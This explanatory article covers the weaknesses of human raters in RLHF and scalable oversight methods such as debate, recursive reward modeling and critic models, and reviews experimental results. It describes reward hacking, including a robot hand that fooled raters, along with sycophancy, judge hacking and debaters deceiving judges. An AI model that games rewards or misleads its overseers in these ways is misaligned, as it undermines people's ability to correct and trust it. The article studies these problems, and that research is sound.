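# Weaknesses of human raters and the scalable oversight proposals meant to fix them

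## How do raters' judgments train a model, and where do they fail?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Predicting text well does not make a model's answers reliably helpful or truthful, so developers train it further on judgments of its outputs. Many of those judgments come from raters, who are people, usually paid, who read the model's answers and record which is better. The standard method for using their judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It relies on people often finding it easier to recognize a good answer than to write one or define one in advance.

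For some tasks, recognizing a good answer is also hard. Raters may lack the knowledge to spot an error or the time to look for it. They may accept a wrong answer because it is well written, and they may judge the same pair of answers differently on different days. Researchers have proposed several methods, known as scalable oversight, for getting dependable judgments from raters despite these weaknesses.

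### From a comparison to a trained model

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: collecting human feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimizing the policy. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response.

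Suppose a rater has a 300-page clinical trial report and two summaries of it written by the same model. According to summary A, the drug cut hospital admissions by a fifth and patients tolerated it well. According to summary B, the benefit appeared only in a subgroup that the investigators picked after seeing the data, and several patients left the trial with liver damage. Summary B is accurate. The rater picks one of the two and moves on to the next pair.

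Developers usually ask for this kind of choice because numerical scores are harder to give. Casper and colleagues note that people calibrate such scores poorly, agree less with one another when giving them, and have to think harder. But a choice alone doesn't show how much better the preferred option was.

To get from choices to scores, developers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

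$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Here $P$ is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers A to B. The rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$ are numbers that represent how good each output is as a response to the prompt. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, converts any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50 percent. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 73 percent, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 95 percent.

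Nobody observes these rewards. The reward model, often itself a language model with an output layer that returns one number, estimates them. For each recorded pair, with winner $y^+$ and loser $y^-$, training reduces the quantity

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))}\right)$$

which is large when the reward model scores the loser above the winner. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Since only differences matter, adding ten to every score would change nothing, and a score of 7 has no meaning by itself.

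The formula assumes that all outputs to a prompt lie on one scale of quality. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways in which people violate this assumption. Their preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), and different raters can want different things. The fitting procedure still gives each output a single score. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show that in the ideal case of unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, this score ranks outputs by how often each would be preferred to a randomly drawn alternative, which is the voting rule known as the Borda count.

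In the last step the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left to itself this process can push the model into strange text, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The objective is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

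where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, KL a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ the strength of the optimization. If training reached the exact optimum, the new probability of each response would be proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r}$.

That exponential can amplify rater error. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer the misleading summary A to B. Under Bradley–Terry the reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, and a model that used to write A and B equally often will now write A $1.5^{\beta}$ times as often as B. A's share of the two is 60 percent at $\beta = 1$, 88 percent at $\beta = 5$ and 98 percent at $\beta = 10$. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the policy.

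### Four ways to pick the wrong summary

The rater may not know that a subgroup chosen after the fact is weak evidence. Extra time does little to fix such limited expertise. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which people with unlimited time to check model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors.

A biostatistician would know what to look for but could still miss the liver cases if they are in a table on page 212 and the schedule allows twenty minutes. Both summaries are short, but the source is too long to check in that time. Long outputs cause the same difficulty, and "inability to check long outputs" covers both problems. Raters who are paid a fixed sum per example earn more by hurrying, which can make checking even less thorough.

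Summary A also reads better because it is fluent and definite, while B hedges. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, in preference data, a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Persuadability is a separate weakness from ignorance because the output itself misleads the rater. Someone who would otherwise have guessed becomes convinced of something false.

The same rater can also judge inconsistently. A rater who chose A on Monday might choose B when shown the same pair on a Friday evening after a hundred others. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, distinguish this from the better-studied disagreement between raters with different backgrounds. They hypothesize that a rater's judgments change as attention and mood shift with the conditions of the work, for instance after long exposure to distressing material. They include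 a plan for testing this but report no measurements.

### Random, systematic and exploited error

What these lapses do to the trained model depends on whether they cancel out.

Random error varies from one judgment to the next and averages out over independent judgments. If each rater independently has a 70 percent chance of choosing the accurate summary, a majority of 11 raters chooses it about 92 percent of the time and a majority of 25 about 98 percent. Collecting more judgments reduces the error in the combined result, and calmer conditions make each judgment less noisy.

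Systematic errors recur in the same direction. Suppose each rater has a 70 percent chance of choosing the wrong summary because it is better written. A majority of 25 raters will then choose it 98 percent of the time, and collecting more labels only reinforces the mistake in the reward model. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists likely sources of systematic error, including limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. Fixing these errors requires changing who makes the judgment, what that person sees, or what question they have to answer.

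Rater inconsistency can produce either random noise or systematic bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that if raters' states vary independently around a stable preference, they act like ordinary noise. If raters are often tired or distressed for long stretches, and those states push judgments in one direction, averaging doesn't remove the bias, even when one rater's state is unrelated to another's. If raters' states also vary together because everyone works under the same conditions, a thousand labels provide less information than a thousand independent ones would.

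Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied how one systematic error, sycophancy, passes from reward models to the policy. Sycophancy is agreement with a user's stated belief when the belief is false. They added a user's wrong opinion to factual questions, generated 64 responses endorsing the opinion and 64 correcting it for each question, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidate answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others.

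They show mathematically that if the Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences correctly and data are unlimited, the reward model favors agreement on average exactly when the raters' average log-odds do. But the experiment measured reward models, which can also come to favor agreement by generalizing badly from sound labels. The 30 to 40 percent figure is therefore not a direct estimate of rater bias.

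A mistake can also do harm even if it is rare in the original data, provided the model finds it during training. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward by exploiting its errors instead of doing the task better. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained with human feedback to grasp an object. The hand instead learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping to the raters because they saw flat images of the three-dimensional scene.

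Some of the errors a model can exploit are in the reward model, which is trained on a finite sample of judgments and becomes unreliable on outputs unlike that sample. Developers handle these errors by limiting how far the policy drifts from the starting model and by collecting new labels on the policy's current outputs. New labels do not help when the error is the rater's, since the raters looking at the robot hand would approve it again. Exploiting the errors of whoever decides the outcome, whether a human rater or a model standing in for one, is called judge hacking. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the errors remaining after training for human approval are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A remedy for this kind of error has to work even when training rewards the model for getting around it.

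### What Casper and colleagues called tractable and what they called fundamental

The survey by Casper and colleagues remains the usual starting point for classifying these problems. It labels each of 23 problems as tractable if better practice within RLHF could address it, or fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer RLHF. Casper and colleagues call the distinction soft and several cases marginal.

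Of the ten problems with human feedback, they judged six tractable:

- choosing representative raters and getting good feedback from them
- raters with harmful biases or opinions
- raters who deliberately poison the data
- simple mistakes from limited time, attention or care
- raters who do not see all the relevant information
- biases that enter through the choice of examples

They thought better selection, training, working conditions and data curation could address most of these problems. They called four fundamental: people cannot evaluate difficult tasks well, people can be misled, quality costs money, and richer forms of feedback take more effort. For the first two, they reasoned that human cognitive capacity is too limited to expect people to evaluate superhuman work on complex tasks, and that human fallibility "cannot fully be overcome, especially against optimization pressure from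 the learned policy."

"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" classifies reward hacking and poor generalization by the reward model as fundamental problems, along with the difficulty of fitting one person's values, or a whole society's, into a single reward function. It classifies evaluating a reward model as difficult and expensive but tractable. It also considers most problems with training the policy tractable, except that policies can behave badly in deployment despite correct rewards during training, and that optimal agents tend to seek power.

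Limited expertise and persuadability therefore count as fundamental problems. Inconsistency mostly comes from simple mistakes, which they considered tractable, though not fully avoidable. They also warned that raters' mistakes can be correlated, and quality control that looks for disagreement will miss an error that all the raters make.

Problems caused by an answer's length are harder to classify. A rater who skims a one-page answer needs more time. But no realistic schedule leaves time to check every claim in a 300-page report, so the problem there involves the trade-off between cost and quality that the same survey calls fundamental.

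### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight means methods for reliably supervising a model on tasks that its supervisors cannot judge unaided. AISI describes the underlying idea as reducing harder problems to easier ones on which human judgment is reliable. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) treats tasks that people cannot judge unaided as the hardest of three kinds. In the first kind, a person can demonstrate the task. In the second, a person cannot perform the task but can still judge the result, such as a backflip by a robot with an unfamiliar body. In the third, a person cannot tell whether an answer is right even when it is explained, so ordinary RLHF has no reliable judgments to learn from.

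In debate, two models argue against each other and a judge picks the winner. Task decomposition splits the work into parts small enough for a person to do or check. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) develops a version called iterated amplification. One of its examples is a question about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, which is similar to the trial report. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Leike and colleagues (2018) proposed recursive reward modeling, in which models trained on human preferences help provide feedback for more capable models. Process supervision rewards each step of a solution as well as, or instead of, the final answer.

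| Proposal | Difficulty its authors had in view | Closest rater weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Tasks too complicated to judge directly; flaws too subtle for the judge to detect | Limited expertise |
| Recursive reward modeling | Evaluations too hard for a person without help | Limited expertise |
| Task decomposition | Tasks "beyond human scale", including material too large for one person to read | Inability to check long outputs |
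| Process supervision | Multi-step problems, where a reward for the final answer alone is sparse | Inability to check long outputs, in part |

The match for process supervision is loose, because sparse reward is a difficulty for the training algorithm as much as for the rater.

The table has no separate rows for persuadability and inconsistency. Irving and colleagues list one form of persuadability, belief bias, among the reasons debate might fail. Belief bias is the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. They suggest majority votes, training and better selection of judges as possible fixes. Inconsistency gets even less attention. According to Bowkis and colleagues, current protocols, including debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling, assume that a single human can judge each subtask clearly and correctly.

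## Can debate help a rater who lacks expertise?

A rater who cannot tell which of two summaries is accurate may still be able to tell whether a specific objection to one of them is valid. Debate relies on this by having a second model find and explain the error in the first model's answer, so the rater only has to judge the explanation.

### The game

In the version Irving and colleagues proposed, two models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one model's gain is the other's loss, so they gain nothing by cooperating to fool the judge. During training, one model can play both sides. After training, users can take the opening answer without running the debate.

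The full case for an answer might fill a book, but a debate has to be short enough for a person to follow. The debaters keep it short by pursuing a single point of disagreement. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about counting prime numbers, and the illustration also works on a small scale.

Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but one debater, Alice, claims seven. Whenever her opponent, Bob, disputes a total, the rules require Alice to give a separate total for each half of that range. Bob then picks the half whose total he thinks is wrong.

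1. Alice claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the range 9 to 16.
2. Alice claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob disputes 13 to 16.
3. Alice claims one prime from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob disputes 15 to 16.
4. Alice claims that 15 is prime and 16 is not. Bob disputes 15.

The judge divides 15 by 3, and Bob wins. The judge only had to check that each pair of totals added up and test one number, without counting the primes. Alice could not escape by moving the error, because two true totals for the halves cannot add up to a false total for the whole. If she had started with six, she could have given true totals at every step, and Bob would have had no false total to challenge. Each step halves the range, so a dispute about a million numbers takes about twenty steps.

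Debates in ordinary language work in a similar way, though less exactly. Suppose Alice defends the misleading summary's claim that patients in the clinical trial tolerated the drug well. Bob replies that several patients left the trial with liver damage, and he quotes the table on page 212 of the report. Alice has to dispute what the table shows or explain why it doesn't matter. If she switches to a different argument instead, she should lose. The rater probably would never have found the table alone, but can easily read it once Bob quotes it.

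### Why a weak judge might be enough

Irving and colleagues supported the proposal with an argument from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory different problems require. They replaced the human judge with a program, $H$, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

Such a program can answer the questions in the class P on its own. If a model gives it a proposed solution to check, it can also answer the questions in NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. A rater in ordinary RLHF is in roughly this position, because they have to recognize a good result but not produce one.

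With a second model that replies to the first, the judge can settle questions of the form

$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)$$

Alice wins the debate on question $q$ if there is an opening statement $x$ she can make such that, for every reply $y$, the judge rules in favor of $x$. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition.

If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a judge with perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof uses a standard theorem that every PSPACE problem has an equivalent formula of this alternating kind. Counting primes is a PSPACE problem. There are $2^n$ numbers with up to $n$ binary digits, too many to check one by one when $n$ is large, but the debate takes only about $n$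 steps.

Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, adding an opponent greatly extends what a judge of fixed ability can supervise. But the theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and the judge never gets the final step wrong, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy.

Debate on real questions relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Arithmetic guarantees this in the prime-counting game, but nothing guarantees it for claims about medicine or history. The correct answer may depend on a concept the judge doesn't understand, or on many pieces of weak evidence that the judge has to weigh together. A liar may also win through rhetoric, and a long argument may contain a flaw that neither debater can locate.

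An honest debater might also need more computing power than any real model has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses this problem in the formal setting. In its protocols, the debater with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even if it is limited to polynomial time and its opponent has exponentially more computing power.

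Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random. Two programs that could see the whole image then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The correct digit won 88.9 percent of the time if the program arguing for a wrong digit had to commit to one in advance, and 74.4 percent if it did not. The programs could choose misleading pixels, but every pixel they revealed had to come from the image. Later experiments also commonly let debaters show the judge authentic evidence that it could not otherwise see.

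### Experiments with written passages, 2022 to 2024

The first tests with human judges found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a long passage to write one argument for a correct answer and one for an incorrect answer. Judges with limited access to the passage were no more accurate with the arguments than without them.

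*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by an overlapping team, added a round of counterarguments. The judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could consult the passage. They answered 74.8 percent of the questions correctly without any arguments, 72.8 percent after reading the arguments, and 72.2 percent after reading the counterarguments too. The differences were not statistically significant.

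The judges who saw no arguments still saw short extracts that the writers had selected from the passage as evidence. The earlier study had found that such extracts improved accuracy. The arguments added no measurable improvement beyond what the extracts provided.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, read a science fiction story that the judge could not read. The judge saw only a question about the story, two possible answers and the debaters' arguments. In each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations so that the judge could trust them.

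The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer. They assigned that answer at random, so the consultant argued for a wrong answer half the time. The consultant had twice as much space per turn as a debater, which kept the total amount of argument and quotation per round equal in both formats.

Human judges chose the correct answer 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy. Debates were also about a third shorter. The consultant had obscured the relevant evidence in 52 percent of the judges' errors under consultancy, and the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation in 46 percent of their errors under debate. Michael and colleagues reasoned that more skilled experts would make consultancy less accurate and debate more accurate. But they found no difference between debate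 and consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human experts, perhaps because the model was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving. The comparison with human experts was not perfectly controlled, because the team introduced consultancy partway through the study.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find an advantage for debate with models as debaters, again using passages hidden from the judge. With stronger model judges, accuracy after debate reached 75.6 percent, compared with 92.5 percent for an expert judge. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by having them write several arguments and selecting the most convincing. This raised the judge's accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy, as Michael and colleagues had expected.

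*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to tasks without a hidden text, such as mathematics, coding and logic. Weaker models judged stronger ones. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers randomly assigned which answer the consultant argued for. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate did better on reading tasks where only the debaters could see the text, but results on the other tasks were mixed.

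The clear gains up to 2024 therefore came from experiments in which the debaters could read something the judge could not. An honest debater in that position can often win by finding the right quotation. But people who lack expertise frequently have the whole document and don't know which parts of it matter.

### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Kenton and colleagues' results depended on the baseline they compared debate with. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a person evaluates the claims of one expert who may be lying. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people are in much the same position when they decide whether to accept a single model's answer. But ordinary models, unlike the expert in consultancy, do not defend a wrong answer exactly half the time.

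Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that random consultancy is too easy to beat because half the time the rater hears only the wrong side. If debate does better, that may only be because the rater always hears both sides.

The obvious alternative is open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to defend, but this creates the opposite problem. When Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose its answer to grade-school math problems, it argued for the correct one more than 90 percent of the time. A judge who believed everything the model said would therefore look very accurate without overseeing it, and would have no defense against a less honest future model.

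They propose measuring how much better a model does by telling the truth. Their metric, the agent score difference, is

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

$p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability that the judge assigns to the true answer after a model argues for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability that the judge assigns to the false answer after a model argues for that one. The score is the difference between their natural logarithms, so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 give a score of about 0.29. A positive score means that the model gets more reward for honesty than for lying, which is what matters for training. The score doesn't depend on how often current models choose to be honest.

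A small demonstration with 100 math problems and GPT-4o-mini as the judge used a variant of this metric that runs from −2 to 2. The judge scored 1.24 working alone, about 1.4 with debate and about 0.3 with consultancy, so debate helped only a little and consultancy was worse than no help. In terms of probability, the judge assigned the true answer an average probability of about 81 percent when working alone and about 85 percent after debates in which both sides spoke simultaneously.

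*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compares debate with double consultancy, in which a separate consultant argues for each answer but the two do not respond to each other. On questions classed as easy, the model judge was right 73.5 percent of the time with one consultant, 82.2 percent with two and 82.5 percent with debate. On hard questions, the figures were 56.7, 62.0 and 65.7 percent. Hearing both sides accounted for almost all of debate's advantage over a single consultant on the easy questions and more than half of it on the hard ones, and letting the models respond to each other added the rest.

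### Human judges without a hidden text

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with people who lacked knowledge of a subject, without giving the debaters a special text to read. The study had 507 participants across five conditions, some of which involved group decisions. In the basic debate condition, each participant chose between two statements about an unfamiliar development in science or technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The participant then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy condition, the participant questioned a single copy that defended one of the statements.

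The researchers balanced each condition so that about half the participants began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, tends to accept false statements about how governments regulated them. Accuracy before the debate therefore reflects this design rather than how much the public knows about these topics.

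Accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it, which was statistically significant (p = 0.028). With consultancy, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could be due to chance.

Even after the debate, participants did only slightly better than chance. The reported percentages correspond to 53 correct answers from 92 people, and a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 47 to 67 percent, which includes 50 percent. The debate group also started below chance, unlike the consultancy group, so its accuracy would have risen toward 50 percent even if the debate had only made people discard their first impressions and guess again. People's judgments improved after reading a debate, but the experiment doesn't show that they could reliably identify the truth.

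An earlier experiment makes the improvement more believable. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy.

Both results are well below the 84 percent that Michael and colleagues found. Their judges could rely on genuine quotations from the story, whereas Carro and colleagues' participants had no passage to check the debaters' claims against. This might explain part of the gap, although the questions and debaters also differed.

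Participants' confidence after the debate helped predict whether they were correct. Carro and colleagues pooled the answers that participants in the basic debate and human group conditions gave before any group discussion. Overall, 61.3 percent of these answers were correct, compared with 74.0 percent among participants who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Developers could therefore improve the training data by discarding uncertain judgments, though this would leave them with fewer judgments.

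Model judges reading debates on the same topics gave mixed results, even when the researchers had not instructed them to hold any particular belief:

| Model judge | Correct before debate (%) | Correct after debate (%) | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85 | 90.40 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93 | 95.96 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84 | 91.33 | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.36 | 84.85 | No |
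| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26 | 78.95 | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | Yes |

Most of these models could already answer correctly without debate, so debate could do little to improve their accuracy and could still reduce it. With debate, the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from fairly high to roughly chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief.

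To study mistaken beliefs directly, they also instructed some model judges to hold a false view of the topic. Debate corrected some of these judges but not others. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 3.5 to 20.2 percent correct, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent. These figures are hard to interpret because the judges had instructions both to adopt a perspective and to abandon it if the arguments were strong enough. A judge that kept its false view may just have been following the first instruction.

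### When a critic knows better than the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tried to identify when debate helps a judge who can already see all the relevant material. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and defended it. A second copy of that model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, where the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

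The judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying incorrect ones, so a judge who approves everything scores poorly. Debate raised the score for three of the five pairs of models, by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points, though one of the 14-point gains shrank to 7.3 with a simpler prompt. For the other two pairs, the changes were 1.4 and −0.2 points, neither statistically significant.

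Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling whether a solution was correct. It didn't help in the other two, where the critic and the judge were about equally good. To measure this, Elasky and colleagues had the critic give its verdict before the arguments began, then compared its verdicts with those the judge gave when it saw only the problem and the solution.

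The judges also differed in how they used the criticism. Judges in the successful pairs usually checked it, for example by working through a counterexample to the proposed program. In one of the failed pairs, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. It tended to summarize the critic's claims instead of testing them.

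When debate worked, its main effect was a drop of 7 to 10 percentage points in the share of incorrect solutions that judges approved. This is valuable for training because approving a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. Arnesen and colleagues likewise found that judges were as accurate after one turn of debate as after two, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues saw no effect from doubling the number of turns. These results fit poorly with the complexity argument, in which extra turns let a weak judge settle harder questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that their problems may have been too simple to need extra turns, but so far the experiments support having an opponent much more than having a long exchange.

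Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs, so they treat their explanation as a hypothesis. In each pair, the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were either both present or both absent, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The successful pairs were also the most capable. All the judges were models, and a person with little expertise might be even more inclined to accept a confident critic's claims without checking them.

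### Which missing expertise does debate supply?

The results so far suggest that debate mainly supplies missing facts and points out errors that the judge can verify. In the hidden-passage experiments, the debaters provided quotations. In Carro and colleagues' study, the debaters gave people facts about unfamiliar technologies. Elasky and colleagues' judges already had the whole problem, but the critic could direct them to the case where the solution failed.

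There is much less evidence that debate can replace the training needed to evaluate those facts. In the misleading trial summary, almost any rater will see that the liver damage matters once a debater quotes page 212. The summary's other error, the claimed reduction in hospital admissions, is harder to challenge. A debater can quote the section showing that the investigators chose the subgroup after seeing the data, but a rater with no statistical training may not see why that matters. The opposing debater can reply, truthfully, that medical researchers often analyze subgroups.

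The honest debater would then have to explain that if researchers examine enough subgroups, one will probably show a benefit by chance. It might compare this to flipping twenty coins several times each and reporting only the one that landed on heads most often. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters could keep breaking a dispute down until they reached a step that an ordinary person could judge. They also recognized that debaters might be unable to convince a judge of some arguments if the judge doesn't understand probabilistic reasoning. The experiments with stories, little-known technologies and programming problems did not test whether a few turns of debate can teach a rater such reasoning.

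## Can AI assistants extend what a rater is able to judge?

Developers can train a model to assist the rater. They would train it on human judgments, like any other model, and then use it when the rater has to judge something harder. For example, a rater with no statistical training could ask it why a result from a subgroup chosen after the fact is weak evidence. In a debate, that explanation would come from an opponent trying to win.

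### Recursive reward modeling, step by step

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed repeating this process to reach tasks that nobody could judge unaided:

1. Choose a task whose results people can judge on their own, and use ordinary RLHF to train an assistant, $A_1$, on their judgments.
2. Choose a harder task. People judge the results with help from $A_1$, and their judgments train $A_2$.
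3. Use $A_2$ to help people judge a still harder task, which trains $A_3$, and so on.

An assistant might summarize material, supply background information or do part of the evaluation. One of Leike and colleagues' examples is a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take too long, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Most educated people could do these jobs themselves, so they can also judge whether an assistant does them well.

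For the clinical trial report, $A_1$ might learn to list every patient who left the trial and why. Raters could check short lists against a few pages of records. They would then use the lists to judge summaries of whole trials, and those judgments would train $A_2$. $A_2$ could then summarize dozens of trials for a rater judging a treatment guideline written by $A_3$.

Like RLHF, the procedure assumes that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer may be as hard as answering the question. They argue that asking the model for an explanation solves this problem, because explanations are typically easier to check than to write. Each assistant's job must also be simpler than the task it helps to judge, and together the assistants must cover everything that matters. For example, if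 nobody checks what a summary says about side effects, training can push that part of the summary in any direction.

Mistakes can also pass from one level to the next. Suppose hurried raters approve lists from $A_1$ that leave out patients who withdrew for "personal reasons" after abnormal liver tests. Raters who rely on these lists will give high marks to summaries that ignore the same patients. $A_2$ therefore learns to ignore them too, and nobody is looking at the liver tests when $A_3$ writes the guideline.

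Leike and colleagues left open whether such errors grow or shrink as the process continues. A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of judgments that each level newly gets wrong, and $c$ the share of inherited errors that it catches. Ignoring overlaps, the share of wrong judgments at level $k$ is

$$e_k = \varepsilon + (1-c)\,e_{k-1}$$

If each level introduces new errors in 5 percent of the judgments ($\varepsilon$ = 5 percent) and none are corrected, a quarter of the judgments are wrong by the fifth level. If each level corrects half of the errors it inherits, the share of wrong judgments stays at or below 10 percent however many levels there are.

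Leike and colleagues suggested keeping errors from building up by using groups of assistants or by training assistants to look for mistakes. They also suggested that the assistants might be copies of one model, but copies with the same blind spot would miss the same errors, so $c$ would be close to zero for those errors.

### Critics for summaries and code

Critics, models that point out flaws in an answer, are the part of this plan that researchers have built and tested most directly. Two OpenAI experiments with models that are now several generations old showed that critics could help raters.

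Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model on human-written critiques of short summaries. They then asked raters to list every flaw they could find in other summaries. Some raters also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. These raters found about 50 percent more flaws, although most of the additional ones were minor.

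Raters who adopt more critiques might also adopt more false ones. To check this, Saunders and colleagues asked some people to write misleading summaries with a flaw that was hard to detect. Other raters found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time with the model's help and 27 percent without it, so even the assisted raters missed more than half of the flaws. The summary writers judged 71 percent of the assisted raters' critiques valid, compared with 73 percent for unassisted raters. The help therefore produced many more valid critiques with little change in the proportion of false ones.

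The models could also recognize flawed answers without being able to explain what was wrong, and recognition alone does not help the rater. Saunders and colleagues found no clear evidence that the gap between recognizing and explaining flaws shrank as models got larger.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to critique computer code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written programs and describe each one. The contractors then compared critiques of the altered programs, and the researchers used those comparisons to train the critic. Because the contractors had planted the bugs, they could tell whether a critique had found them, even if they would have struggled to find the same bugs in someone else's code.

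CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. For naturally occurring bugs in a model's code, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases. McAleese and colleagues thought the reviewers caught fewer bugs mainly because they made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they sometimes lacked specialist knowledge. CriticGPT may therefore have compensated for the reviewers' limited thoroughness as much as for their limited expertise.

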